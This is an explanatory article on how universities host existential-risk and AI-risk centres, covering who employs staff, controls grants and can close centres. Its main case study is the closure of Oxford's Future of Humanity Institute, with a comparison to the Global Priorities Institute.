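# Where universities place existential-risk and AI-risk centres: single faculties and cross-university bodies

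## Who employs, pays for and can close a university research centre

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Since the mid-2000s several universities have opened centres to study such risks, with a growing focus on artificial intelligence. Some centres sit inside a single faculty, as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did in Philosophy from 2005 to 2024. Others belong to a larger body, such as Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which groups centres from several disciplines.

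A centre's placement in a university is defined by the unit it answers to and the unit that administers it. Placement matters mainly when a director wants to hire and the university does not, or when a grant is about to end and somebody has to decide whether the staff stay. The head of the host unit usually makes these decisions. The host unit is the faculty, department or other body that employs the centre's staff and runs its accounts. A faculty institute is a research centre whose host unit is a single faculty or department. An umbrella body brings together centres or programmes from several disciplines and may or may not be their host unit, so a centre's name is a poor guide to who is in charge.

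### The tiers above a centre

A research centre is normally not a legal person, so it cannot own money or employ anyone. The university does both, acting through particular officers and committees. W. J. Astle, a member of Cambridge's Council, pointed out in the Cambridge University Reporter (2025), the university's official journal, that the statutes give the University the powers of a natural person to hold property and enter into transactions. A dispute between a centre and its faculty is therefore a dispute within one legal person about which office may use its powers.

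Oxford has three main tiers: the central university, whose executive is Council; four divisions, each a group of related faculties and departments; and the faculties and departments themselves. Under the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 17 of 2002* (2002), which Council last amended in October 2025, a divisional board oversees budgets, space and staffing but leaves their day-to-day running to the faculties and departments. The board also reviews faculties from time to time, oversees fund-raising in its subject area and approves academic appointments. The list of the board's duties has no separate item for centres inside a faculty. The closest item requires the board to bear in mind the needs of "small units and interdisciplinary activities" when drawing up five-year plans.

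If the director of an institute inside the Philosophy Faculty took a complaint about the faculty to the Humanities Board, the faculty would already have two votes there. The chairs of all nine humanities faculties sit on the board by right, and so does Philosophy's vice-chair. The director has no seat by right, although the board may co-opt up to four extra members.

Cambridge's governing body is the Regent House, a large assembly of academic and senior staff. The Council is the main executive body, and the General Board supervises academic matters. Below them are Schools, roughly equivalent to Oxford's divisions, and then faculties and departments. G. R. Evans, an emeritus professor, reviewed the rules in the Cambridge University Reporter when the General Board proposed turning an institute of public policy into a department. The university creates a School by Special Ordinance and a faculty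 by Grace, a formal decision of the Regent House. The rulebook does not similarly define "institute", though Evans counted well over five hundred uses of the word and its variants there. Oxford also uses the word for different kinds of body. Its Internet Institute is a full constituent unit of the Social Sciences Division, with a head who sits on the divisional board, while other Oxford institutes are hosted by a faculty.

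### What the host unit controls

The host unit exercises most of its power through routine administration, beginning with permission to create a post. The University of Oxford's Nuffield Department of Medicine requires an approval form from the hiring manager before any recruitment, even to refill a vacant post. Under Oxford's *Recruitment Protocol in MPLS* (the Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences Division), a department must get whatever approval the protocol requires to fill a post, even one it has already budgeted for. For senior posts, the decision moves up from the department to the division, whose consent the university requires for every associate professorship and statutory chair, whoever pays.

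The host unit then runs the appointment and convenes the panel, which decides what counts as a good candidate. The centre's director will usually sit on the panel and may have the most influence, but the host makes the appointment. In an advertisement for the Global Priorities Institute's *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*, the employer was the Faculty of Philosophy, the manager was the institute's director, and the successful economist would be an associate member of the Department of Economics. This arrangement works well until two of the three bodies disagree, and then the employer has the most power.

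A fixed-term contract has an end date, usually tied to a grant, and lapses unless the host unit renews it. The Oxford Department of International Development (2024) stated the usual condition in an advertisement for a policy officer: any extension would depend on further funding. Under UK law, an employee who has spent four years on successive fixed-term contracts generally becomes permanent unless the employer can objectively justify the arrangement. A permanent contract does not guarantee funding for the salary, though, and employers can still make people redundant when a grant ends. Departments also set their own criteria for moving people off fixed terms. The University of Oxford's *Policy for transfer to permanent research posts*, which covers its primary care department, lists as one criterion a post of at least grade 10, or a clinical equivalent, while early-career researchers commonly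 start at grade 7.

A director can negotiate a grant, but only the university can enter into the agreement, and it will ordinarily want the host unit's consent first. The money then goes into an account that the host unit runs. Most of it is restricted funding, which the university may spend only on the purpose the funder named, so a faculty cannot divert it to its own lectureships, though it is not obliged to hire anybody with it.

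An endowment is the most secure funding a centre can have, but it still comes with people who oversee it. For Cambridge's new public policy department, the General Board proposed that the fund be administered, and its income spent, by the head of the department and two managers from outside it, the head of the School and the chair of the faculty.

Closure is the least codified of these powers. Oxford's divisional boards consider proposals to reorganise faculties and departments and make recommendations to Council, but the list of the boards' responsibilities includes no procedure for closing a centre that exists only inside a faculty. By contrast, under its *Policy and procedures for approving and monitoring centres*, the University of Essex normally approves a centre for three years, after which a research committee reviews the centre's report and recommends either another three years or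 closure.

At Cambridge, how a centre can be closed depends largely on whether it has its own regulations. The university needed a Grace, in February 2012, to rescind those of its Centre of African Studies, though losing its regulations does not in itself end a centre's work. A plan to close something large also goes to the university's central bodies. In February 2026, after student protests and a meeting of the General Board, the university dropped a plan to close its veterinary school (McGachy, 2026, *Cambridge vet school saved from closure*). A centre of fifteen researchers on grant money is unlikely to get a protest or a General Board meeting. Its host can stop approving posts and let the contracts run out without any committee having to vote on closure.

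### Overheads, and why a host may not want the money

A faculty might turn down a grant partly because of overheads, which are the costs of buildings, administration and services that a project uses but a funder may not fully pay. British universities add a share of these costs to a project's salaries and travel to calculate its full economic cost.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which runs the country's research councils, typically pays 80% of a project's full cost and leaves the host institution to cover the other 20%, according to its *Research financial sustainability* (2026). On a project with a full cost of £1.25m, the research council pays £1m and the university pays £250,000.

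The gap is larger when applicants understate the cost, which they often do because they think a cheaper bid looks more competitive. If they write £1.1m for a project that costs £1.25m, UKRI pays £880,000, leaving a gap of £370,000. In a position statement, UKRI has asked applicants to give the full cost. It had already told universities that it does not expect matched funding by default, meaning the extra contributions hosts offer to make a bid more attractive.

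Universities recover some of the gap through formula funding. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Update on the new UKRI strategy and delivery plan* put UKRI's formula funding for universities at £2.6bn for 2026–27. The largest part is quality-related research funding, which universities may spend on research as they see fit. But each university shares out this money by its own rules, so a centre's host may bear all of the cost and receive only some of the compensation.

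UKRI's practice of paying 80% of a project's full economic cost applies only to its own grants. Private foundations, which have funded a good deal of the research on existential risk, set their own terms, and many charities pay salaries and direct expenses but refuse some or all of the indirect costs. At Oxford and Cambridge, the indirect costs charged to a charitable grant generally follow the funder's published policy, or are negotiated if it has none. A £1m gift can therefore cost a faculty more or less than a £1m research-council grant, and the head of administration will want to compare the two before anyone signs.

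### Two kinds of umbrella body

Some umbrella bodies raise money, run seminars and choose programmes, while ordinary departments employ the researchers. Others have their own payroll and accounts and are themselves the host unit. King's College London's *Centres & Institutes Approval Procedures* distinguish centres with no more than a "virtual reality" from those that work like a department and employ their own staff. The second kind needs formal approval from the Academic Board before it opens, a rule the university adopted in 2010.

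Oxford's rulebook has no such general test, but individual clauses of the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 2 of 2004* (2004) show the difference. The Language Centre's committee has members from all four divisions. It oversees strategy and advises on the centre's funding needs and choice of director, but its listed powers do not include hiring staff or spending money on its own authority. The Clubs Committee, which looks after student societies, may appoint office staff and is responsible for spending its university allocation. On paper, it is therefore more of a host than the Language Centre's committee. The committee of the Ruskin School of Art goes further still, with the full powers of a faculty board.

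The University of Cambridge made its Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities independent of any faculty or department, but placed it in a School under the General Board's supervision. The university gave the centre its own management committee.

### A £1m grant, from offer to first payday

Suppose a foundation offers £1m over three years for five researchers: two philosophers, two computer scientists and a lawyer. The University of Oxford (2026) advertised a 36-month research post in Earth Sciences at £39,424 to £43,984, which gives a rough guide to their pay. At the midpoint of £41,704, plus an assumed 30% for the employer's pension and national insurance contributions, each researcher costs about £54,200 a year and all five cost about £271,000. Over three years that is £813,000 before any pay rises, which leaves £187,000 for travel, events and overheads. The university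 would take £81,000 if it charged overheads of 10% on salaries, but £203,000 at 25%. The higher charge exceeds the £187,000 left, so one of the contracts would have to be shorter.

The foundation writes to the director, and the university's research office (or, for a gift, its fund-raising office) checks the donor and the terms. Under any arrangement, the grant can stall at this stage over the overhead rate, the donor's reputation or a condition about who controls appointments.

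If the umbrella body hosts the centre, there is one account and one administrator. If departments employ the staff, the money has to reach three departments, which at Oxford belong to three different divisions: Philosophy is in Humanities, Computer Science is in Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences, and Law is in Social Sciences. Each department will want to agree its own costs, so Philosophy may be ready to start while Law is still negotiating office space.

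Each employing unit now approves its posts. Approval is often easier for grant-funded researchers than for other staff. Under the University of Oxford's *Recruitment Protocol in MPLS*, research posts up to grade 10 do not need to go through the division's approval process if external money covers at least 80% of their cost for the whole fixed term. The two computer scientists' posts qualify, but they would not if the department, hoping to keep the researchers longer, offered 36-month contracts with only 28 months of grant money, which is about 78% of the term.

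University-wide hiring restrictions can affect even posts that are fully funded from outside. Under one set of restrictions, the University of Oxford treated full external funding as a ground for an exception, but a department still had to get a form approved. A divisional signature was enough to replace someone who had left, while other cases went on to a panel under the Registrar, the university's chief administrator. All five posts in the example are new, so they would all go to the panel. An umbrella body that hosts its own staff is not exempt, since it is part of the same university.

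Once a post is approved, the employer advertises it, convenes a panel, interviews candidates and completes the paperwork. The checklist in the University of Oxford's *Planning a recruitment* includes references, pre-employment checks, a draft contract and offer letter, and an entry in the personnel system. If there are three employers, each goes through this process, and they may disagree about what makes a strong candidate. Once the new employee is on the payroll, the host unit charges the salary to the grant.

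If a grant has a fixed end date and hiring takes six months longer than planned, about £135,000 of salary money goes unspent. Because the funds are restricted, the centre cannot use that money for something else without the donor's agreement. A foundation may well agree to extend the grant, but a research council has less room to do so. Since April 2026, UKRI has allowed extensions of more than six months in total only for reasons to do with people's circumstances, such as illness.

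A single large host is quicker, but if an umbrella body employs all five staff and falls out with the director, all five posts are at risk. If three departments share the employment instead, a dispute between the director and the Philosophy Faculty puts only two posts at risk. A faculty institute is as quick as the self-hosting umbrella body and carries the same risk, but a philosophy faculty also has to appoint, appraise and perhaps promote two computer scientists and a lawyer.

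### Three tests

The cases at Oxford, Cambridge, Berkeley and Stanford all face the same three tests.

Regulations that only a higher body can rescind would help protect a centre in a dispute with its host, as would permanent posts, a second host willing to take the staff, or a closure procedure with a named committee. A friendly head of faculty offers little protection, since heads of faculty change every few years.

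Whoever can commit a centre's money without asking anyone else controls its budget. A centre that raises all its own money may still lack that control if the host unit can refuse grants, set the overhead or decline to open posts.

A centre has reach across disciplines if it can hire people from outside its host's subject and give them an academic home, including colleagues who can judge their work and students to supervise. Associate membership of another department provides some of this with little burden on anyone. Joint employment provides more, but each department that pays part of the payroll gets a veto over that part, so the centre usually gives up some control of its budget.

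## The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, 2005–2024

The Future of Humanity Institute was a research group at Oxford that studied the long-term prospects of humanity, and existential risk in particular. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding, and it ran for nineteen years. It belonged to both the Oxford Martin School, an umbrella body that funds research programmes across Oxford, and the Faculty of Philosophy. The School paid for much of its early work. The Faculty was its host unit throughout, so it employed the staff and ran the accounts.

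Nearly all the public evidence about how the institute ended comes from people who worked there. Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives the fullest insider history but warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, interviewed Bostrom and many of his former staff. The chair of the faculty declined to comment to him, and the university sent him a statement it had already released. The faculty has not published its reasons, so others can only guess at its motives.

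### Martin School money and a Philosophy employer

James Martin, who had made his money in computing, gave Oxford more than £70m in 2005, its largest gift up to then. Bostrom was a researcher in the Philosophy Faculty at the time. According to Ough, Bostrom heard from a fellow philosopher that Martin wanted to fund research about the future, and made his case to the university's development office. A small part of the gift paid for the institute. Philosophy seems to have become the host because Bostrom already worked there. Neither Sandberg nor Ough describes anyone considering alternatives.

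Besides its grant, the School introduced the institute's researchers to other programmes and supported their policy work abroad, and Martin promoted the institute when he visited Oxford. Within the School, the institute's job was to look for long-term problems that the more specialised programmes would miss. One University of Oxford biography lists Sandberg as a senior research fellow of both the institute and the School.

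Hiring, however, went through the Faculty of Philosophy. Sandberg, who had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, recalls in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a personal post, that he was interviewed in July 2005 and apparently impressed people with his interdisciplinary knowledge and his ability to design websites. Faculty staff assessed him, which shows that a philosophy panel could appoint a neuroscientist, at least to a short research post. The panels still shaped what the institute could do. According to Sandberg's report, some of the people it hired had to produce work that outside faculty members on the panel would understand.

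For several years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. It shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, another Oxford philosophy centre, and worked with it on an EU-funded project about the ethics of human enhancement. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books. Sandberg concedes that the staff may have written a fair number of these to satisfy grants, but they were the kinds of publications a philosophy faculty recognises.

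### Where the money came from

Sandberg gives these figures for the main funders:

| Period | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | £1.3m |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School, programme on future technology | £1.2m |
| 2012–2014 | A private donor, alongside the programme on future technology | £225,000 |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9m |
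| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £760,000 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3m |

He puts the School's share of the institute's funding between 2005 and 2016 at 60%, with 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. This is consistent with the table, where the School's £2.5m is about 60% of a total a little over £4m. But the percentages appear to leave out competitive research grants, including the EU project and $1.8m that the institute's researchers won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. Including these grants would bring the School's share nearer to half.

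Either way, the School was the institute's largest funder for a decade, and the table lists no money from it after 2014. Martin died in 2013, so the institute lost its patron and its main funder within about a year of each other. This happened as Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about the dangers of AI that surpasses human ability, was making the institute famous.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, replaced the School as the main funder. Its two grants totalled £14.9m, more than three times what the School, Amlin and the private donors had together given over the previous decade. The 2018 grant was the largest donation the Philosophy Faculty had received up to then. Sandberg calls the money unrestricted, and staff could indeed choose their research topics and set up their own subgroups with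 wide autonomy. But the faculty was still the employer, so each new job needed its cooperation.

At its peak, shortly before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. In 2018 it opened a programme that gave young researchers two years to learn the field, and it began giving scholarships to doctoral students in subjects including law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. Ough reports that the institute had become larger than its host faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

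The institute had money for more people than it could employ, and a large part of the £13.3m remained unspent. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring and the freezes that followed. At about £54,200 a year for each junior researcher, the estimate used earlier for a £1m grant, 40 people would cost roughly £2.2m a year, so the 2018 grant alone could have paid them for about six years before overheads. Senior staff cost more, but salaries were also lower in 2018.

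### Hiring and paperwork

The institute had the most trouble hiring senior staff. Sandberg writes that senior hires with a home discipline outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange". He does not say exactly where such appointments failed, but the general rules suggest some likely obstacles. The philosophy faculty would have had to judge a senior computer scientist or economist, find that person an academic home and justify a long commitment. An associate professorship would also have needed the division's consent. Hiring a postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract involves few of these obstacles.

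The institute also struggled to employ people without a conventional academic background. Sandberg says this sometimes prevented it from hiring people from under-represented groups. University pay scales were another constraint. Bostrom told Ough about a Yale law graduate who began as an unpaid intern and then took a low-level administrative job that paid very little.

Bostrom thought the faculty was used to replacing people like for like, such as by finding another teacher of ancient philosophy when one retired after forty years. He wanted to change research topics often and hire quickly to match. One former member of his team told Ough that the faculty's slowness had cost the institute a recruit. Niel Bowerman, assistant director from 2015 to 2017, saw a disagreement about what counted as good work, with the faculty valuing much-cited papers in prestigious journals and the institute valuing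 ideas that might improve the world.

The best-remembered complaint is about a small grant. The funder and the university had both approved it, but getting the money into the institute's account within the faculty took 308 emails. An administrator jokingly named a unit of work "the Oxford" after this. At five minutes an email, one Oxford would be more than three working days. This is a single case, and probably an extreme one, but it shows that a host unit's administrators can delay money that the funder and the university have already approved.

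Sometimes the institute could not accept money it was offered. Jan Kulveit, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, led a COVID-19 forecasting project during the first wave and wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. He had an offer of philanthropic funding, but the university found the grant too difficult to take, partly because he needed outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

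The institute also made work for the faculty. The university criticised its staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's magazine version of the same history, adds that the institute bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. None of these lapses is serious by itself, but a faculty office that deals with forty people who behave like this will probably come to dread their emails and may start to check everything.

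### The freeze, 2020

Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. In 2019 the institute's staff used a shared document to brainstorm what might destroy the institute. Many suggested trouble with the administration, and some of them named a hiring freeze.

The freeze came the following year and covered both hiring and fundraising. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement and Sandberg both attribute it to the Faculty of Philosophy, but Ough writes that the university imposed it. If the faculty was responsible, moving to another department might have ended the freeze, whereas a university decision could have applied to the institute anywhere in Oxford. Ough also reports that negotiations occasionally eased the freeze, so someone was still granting exceptions.

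A hiring freeze did more damage to the institute than it would have done to an ordinary department, because the institute relied on short contracts. It hired researchers for two or three years and offered extensions to about 30% of them. Sandberg defends this as the only way to take a chance on unusual candidates, since firing people at Oxford is practically impossible. With such short contracts, the institute had to recruit constantly to stay the same size. A three-year contract signed just before a freeze in late 2020 would run out in late 2023, so most of the junior staff would be gone within three years even if the faculty never dismissed anyone.

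By June 2022 the number of staff had fallen back to its 2017 level. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts and at times worked 22-hour days, left that month. The faculty seconded a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. The governance research team, which had become the institute's largest, had left the university in 2021. The institute also lost the ability to update its website in 2022.

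Around the time the freeze began, Oxford listed the institute among the faculty's major research centres in its philosophy submission to REF 2021, the national assessment of university research. It also submitted Bostrom's work on the dangers of AI as an example of research with influence outside academia, citing sales of more than 250,000 copies of *Superintelligence*. A good result brings a university prestige and money, so the faculty had something to lose if the institute closed, but this did not lead anyone to lift the freeze permanently.

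### Looking for another way to run it

The institute asked Open Philanthropy to argue for more autonomy for the institute in a direct appeal to Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. The attempt was understandable, since a funder that had given £14.9m might expect a hearing. But it might have backfired because, from the faculty's side, an outside donor was asking the vice-chancellor to overrule the people who employed the institute's staff.

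In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had led the programme for young researchers, resigned in a letter to Bostrom, the staff and some of the institute's allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, had little inclination to put effort into communicating with staff, and put his own research ahead of relations with the university, to the institute's detriment. The letter later reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, who told Ough he had hoped it would help the institute improve. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

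Senior staff discussed several ways out, each of which would have changed something different about the institute's position:

- Bostrom could have stayed as research director and handed the management to a chief executive. This would have left Philosophy as the host and tried to repair the relationship.
- The institute could have joined one of Oxford's colleges. Colleges are self-governing and employ their own staff, so this would probably have meant a new employer and new accounts while keeping the Oxford name.
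- It could have moved to Physics. It would then have had a new host unit in a different division.
- It could have left the university altogether.

The institute stayed in the Faculty of Philosophy. Its staff valued the connection with Oxford and were reluctant to leave the university. Talks about a move to Physics came to nothing, and staff suspected that Philosophy had sabotaged them. They may be right, but there are more ordinary explanations. Physics would have taken on an institute with a reputation for being difficult, and physicists would have had to assess its research. A transfer would also presumably have required Philosophy's cooperation over contracts and money, so the institute needed the faculty's agreement to leave it.

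Meanwhile the institute was growing closer to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In 2021 it moved to Trajan House, an office on the edge of Oxford that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar non-profits. In 2022 some of its staff were travelling to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning large donations to research on the long-term future. His business collapsed later that year amid fraud. Ough thinks this damaged the institute's reputation, and that the new office might not have helped its relations with the university. It is unknown whether the scandal or the move influenced the faculty.

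### Suspension, non-renewal and closure

On 9 January 2023 Sandberg posted a document in which Bostrom apologised for an email he had written to a mailing list in 1996. In the email he asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Having learned that a critic was likely to publish the email, Bostrom released it himself and said that he repudiated it completely. Critics of the apology included some of the institute's staff.

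The university suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any institute work. Ough heard that the staff then asked the university for clarity about the institute's future, and that the university refused to discuss it because this was a matter for the director, Bostrom. In August 2023 a representative of the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

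In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, which by then was enough to end the institute. It is unclear how the faculty dealt with the four-year rule on fixed-term contracts, because Sandberg had been there since 2006.

Lewis Hammond, one of the remaining researchers, learned about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker, who told him he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

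### What each side says went wrong

Bostrom described the institute's end in terms of pressure to conform and "death by bureaucracy", in a remark that the Oxford Times quoted from the Guardian. He also pointed out that the institute sat in the philosophy faculty although most of its researchers were not philosophers. He told Ough that the reason Oxford gave him was that it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage the institute. When he asked whether the 1996 email had played any part, the university told him it had not. Oxford has not contradicted this account. Bostrom also said he wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

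Sandberg criticises both the faculty and the institute in his report. He describes the last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". In the lessons, he writes that the institute put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how its messages would sound to other parts of Oxford, and partly failed to manage the change from a small informal group to a large organisation. In his personal post, he attributed the closure to a poor fit with the surrounding administrative culture, comparing the institute to a fish that had outgrown its hole in a coral reef.

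Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was an administrator at the institute for about four years from 2011 and helped to set up its Cambridge counterpart in that time, thinks the public story is too one-sided. When he arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh arranged to meet him once a month to talk through the institute's plans. Nearly everything turned out to be possible, though sometimes the institute had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. The faculty's administrator, for whom the institute had been creating a lot of extra work, was soon working overtime to help it meet deadlines, and once spent Easter Monday sorting out a visa emergency.

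Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Bostrom was right to defend the institute's intellectual independence but should not have fought the faculty over many administrative matters that had little to do with that independence. He also objected to a culture of praising people for working absurd hours instead of fixing the cause.

His account is the most useful of the insiders' because he changed one thing and got a different result from the same faculty. But it is a single case from the early 2010s, when the institute was much smaller, and he says that by the later years the bad feeling had probably become too entrenched for the same change to work. The administrator who sent the 308 emails says Oxford killed the institute over years.

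A former research scholar, Carla Cremer, told Ough that Bostrom's autocratic leadership had overridden warning signs. She suggested that his stubbornness might be good in a philosopher but bad in the head of an institute that has to survive in a political environment. She also thought much of the institute's research was poor.

The university has said very little about the closure. Its spokesperson told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, that it had decided to close the institute after doing so, and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work. In another version of the statement, the university called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. It did not say in either version what was wrong with the existing structure. The bandwidth explanation, which comes only through Bostrom, is plausible for a small faculty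 with a large institute. It does not explain why nobody used some of the unspent grant to pay for more administrators. Possibly the grant's terms did not allow it, or the faculty did not want to supervise more staff.

Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new lab in the same faculty for big-picture thinking about AI. The faculty was evidently willing to host research on broadly this subject, though a new lab creates much less work for a faculty office than forty staff do.

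### Did the placement cause the closure?

Toby Ord, one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, said at its wake that its closure had been "over-determined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. That may well be true, and it makes the claim about placement hard to test, but some evidence does bear on that claim.

The best evidence for the claim is that the faculty used only the ordinary powers of a host unit. By the institute's own account, the faculty froze hiring and fundraising and then let the contracts lapse. The institute had little protection against this, since most of its researchers were on short contracts and no second host was ready to take them. It also needed permission to spend money it had raised itself on a new job. Placement in the faculty did some damage even before relations broke down, since a different host might have found it easier to appoint a senior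 computer scientist.

The institute was in the Faculty of Philosophy for all nineteen years of its existence, so its location there cannot by itself explain why things went wrong after 2018. It was in the same faculty in its first years, when it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and in 2019, when it had about 40 staff and more money than it could spend. Its size, funding and mix of disciplines changed over that time, as did the person in charge of the faculty. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventionally academic centre in the same faculty, also outlived it, which counts against the idea that Philosophy was unable to host this kind of work.

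Ó hÉigeartaigh says that during his years at the institute he had to repair its relations with the Martin School, its umbrella body, as well as with the faculty. If so, the institute would probably have had some of the same trouble had it been based in Physics or a college.

The institute's placement in the faculty probably had more to do with how the dispute ended than with why it started. The faculty was a party to the dispute and also controlled the institute's jobs, so it could win without persuading anyone. The placement may also have become unsuitable as the institute grew, because a faculty that could manage four researchers was not necessarily a good place for forty.

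The institute's connection with the Martin School did not save it. There is little direct evidence about what the School did after its grants stopped, so most of this account is inference. While the School was funding the institute, it had some leverage because it could attach conditions to a renewal or decline to renew. After 2014 it could still invite people to seminars, lend its name and support the institute within the university, but it could not approve a post, extend a contract or release money from an account it did not run. It presumably lacked those powers in 2010 too, when it was the main funder. Its money gave the Faculty of Philosophy a reason to be accommodating, but the faculty always held the formal powers.

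Continued funding from the School might not have been enough. Open Philanthropy was giving far more than the School ever had, and its appeal to the vice-chancellor still failed. A funder's leverage depends on the host wanting the money, and the faculty seems not to have wanted it very much, since it stopped the institute from fundraising.

The outcome might have been different if the Oxford Martin School had been able to employ the institute's staff itself. Ough's list of the rescue plans includes Physics and a college but not the School, which suggests that the School could not or did not want to take over the institute's payroll, or that nobody asked. Ord did go to work on AI governance at the School after the closure, according to Ough's magazine article.

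## Other institutes in the same Oxford faculty

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy used to have three large research centres. *Pre-doctoral Research Fellow in Economics*, a Global Priorities Institute job advertisement, lists them as the Future of Humanity Institute, the Global Priorities Institute and the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, the Uehiro centre left the faculty that October to become a new institute, and the Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. A fourth, the Institute for Ethics in AI, came with a very large gift and still seems to be in the faculty.

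All four institutes began in the same faculty, so the differences in how they fared probably came from something else, such as their funding, staff or relations with the faculty. With only four cases, though, several explanations will fit equally well.

### The Global Priorities Institute, 2018–2025

The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 to study how people with limited resources can do the most good. Its founding director was the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Existential risk was one of several subjects it studied, and the staff disagreed about it. Elliott Thornley worked on how to design an AI that would not resist being switched off, while David Thorstad argued that other researchers had exaggerated the value of reducing existential risk.

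The Faculty of Philosophy employed the institute's economists as well as its philosophers. Three of its advertisements offered these terms:

| Post | Pay | Contract | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior research fellow, economics | Grade 8, £41,526–£49,553 | Four years | Institute's director |
| Pre-doctoral fellow, economics | Grade 6, £29,176–£34,804 | One or two years, as the candidate preferred | Institute's assistant director |
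| Senior research fellow, philosophy | Grade 8, £42,149–£50,296 | Four years | Institute's director |

The Department of Economics did not manage the economists, but it had some involvement. It might ask shortlisted candidates for the senior post to give a talk, and it offered desk space in its building. The pre-doctoral fellows, who were usually preparing to apply for doctorates, spent about a third of their time as research assistants to an Economics academic. At the midpoint of the pay scale, this gave the department roughly £10,700 a year of help, paid through Philosophy. This was a sensible way to win goodwill. The fellows benefited too, and the institute later listed 14 places they had gone on to, including MIT, Stanford and Chicago.

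The Global Priorities Institute's senior posts suited people who wanted an ordinary academic career. The institute asked its senior economist to spend at least half their time on its research agenda and required no teaching. It also welcomed applicants who expected to leave after a year or two for a permanent job elsewhere. Despite the word "senior" in the title, these were fixed-term grade 8 jobs, so the faculty did not have to create a permanent post for an economist.

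The institute brought in more established economists temporarily from other universities. Vivalt wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto and would return in the autumn to teach. She expected to work with one economist on leave from Exeter and another visiting from Warwick. This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty that the Future of Humanity Institute had with senior hires, because the economists keep their permanent jobs and disciplinary colleagues at their home universities, but it also means that they eventually leave.

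The institute's reach into economics also depended heavily on affiliates employed by other universities rather than Oxford. In its list of publications, the papers in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*, two of the most prestigious economics journals, are by affiliates. The institute's own economists published in respected specialist journals such as the *Journal of Development Economics*.

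### Hiring during the other institute's freeze

In 2021, after the hiring freeze on the Future of Humanity Institute had begun, the faculty was still recruiting for the Global Priorities Institute, which shared Trajan House with it. The advertisement for a *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy* offered a four-year contract there. The freeze evidently applied to the Future of Humanity Institute specifically, not to the whole faculty.

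The usual explanation is that the Global Priorities Institute did work the faculty recognised. Ough called it less zany than the Future of Humanity Institute and "more academically legible", in a footnote that still counted it among the survivors. The publication record supports him, since the institute's philosophers published in *Noûs*, *Ethics* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, which a philosophy appointments panel would know well. The advertisement also required an excellent record in peer-reviewed journals, so the institute was selecting for the kind of work the faculty valued.

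Its staffing pattern may have mattered as much. About two dozen people appear as staff authors in the list of publications over seven years, and they were not all there at the same time. An institute with 20 researchers on four-year contracts has to fill about five posts a year. One with 40 researchers on two- or three-year contracts has to fill between 13 and 20 if none are extended. Even if neither institute had done anything wrong, the Future of Humanity Institute would have sent the faculty office several times as many recruitment forms.

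Money does not explain the difference. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to the Global Priorities Institute between 2018 and October 2023, totalling $17.6m. That was around £14m at the exchange rates of the time, close to the £14.9m in Open Philanthropy's two large grants to the Future of Humanity Institute. According to the page *Global Priorities Institute* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, two private philanthropists had also committed £2m when the institute opened.

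The institute may have had a little more control over its money than its neighbour did, because at least some of it did not have to go straight into an account the faculty ran. Open Philanthropy paid its February 2023 grant of £2,065,000 through the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity outside the university. It split the next £2,395,000 into two grants, using both the charity and the university. The faculty still controlled the university jobs.

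### Why it closed

The Global Priorities Institute said in its closing notice that it had closed at the end of July 2025 and that it expected other researchers to continue parts of its work. It described its research, workshops and lectures but did not say why it had closed or who had made the decision. The faculty, the university and Open Philanthropy do not seem to have explained the closure publicly either.

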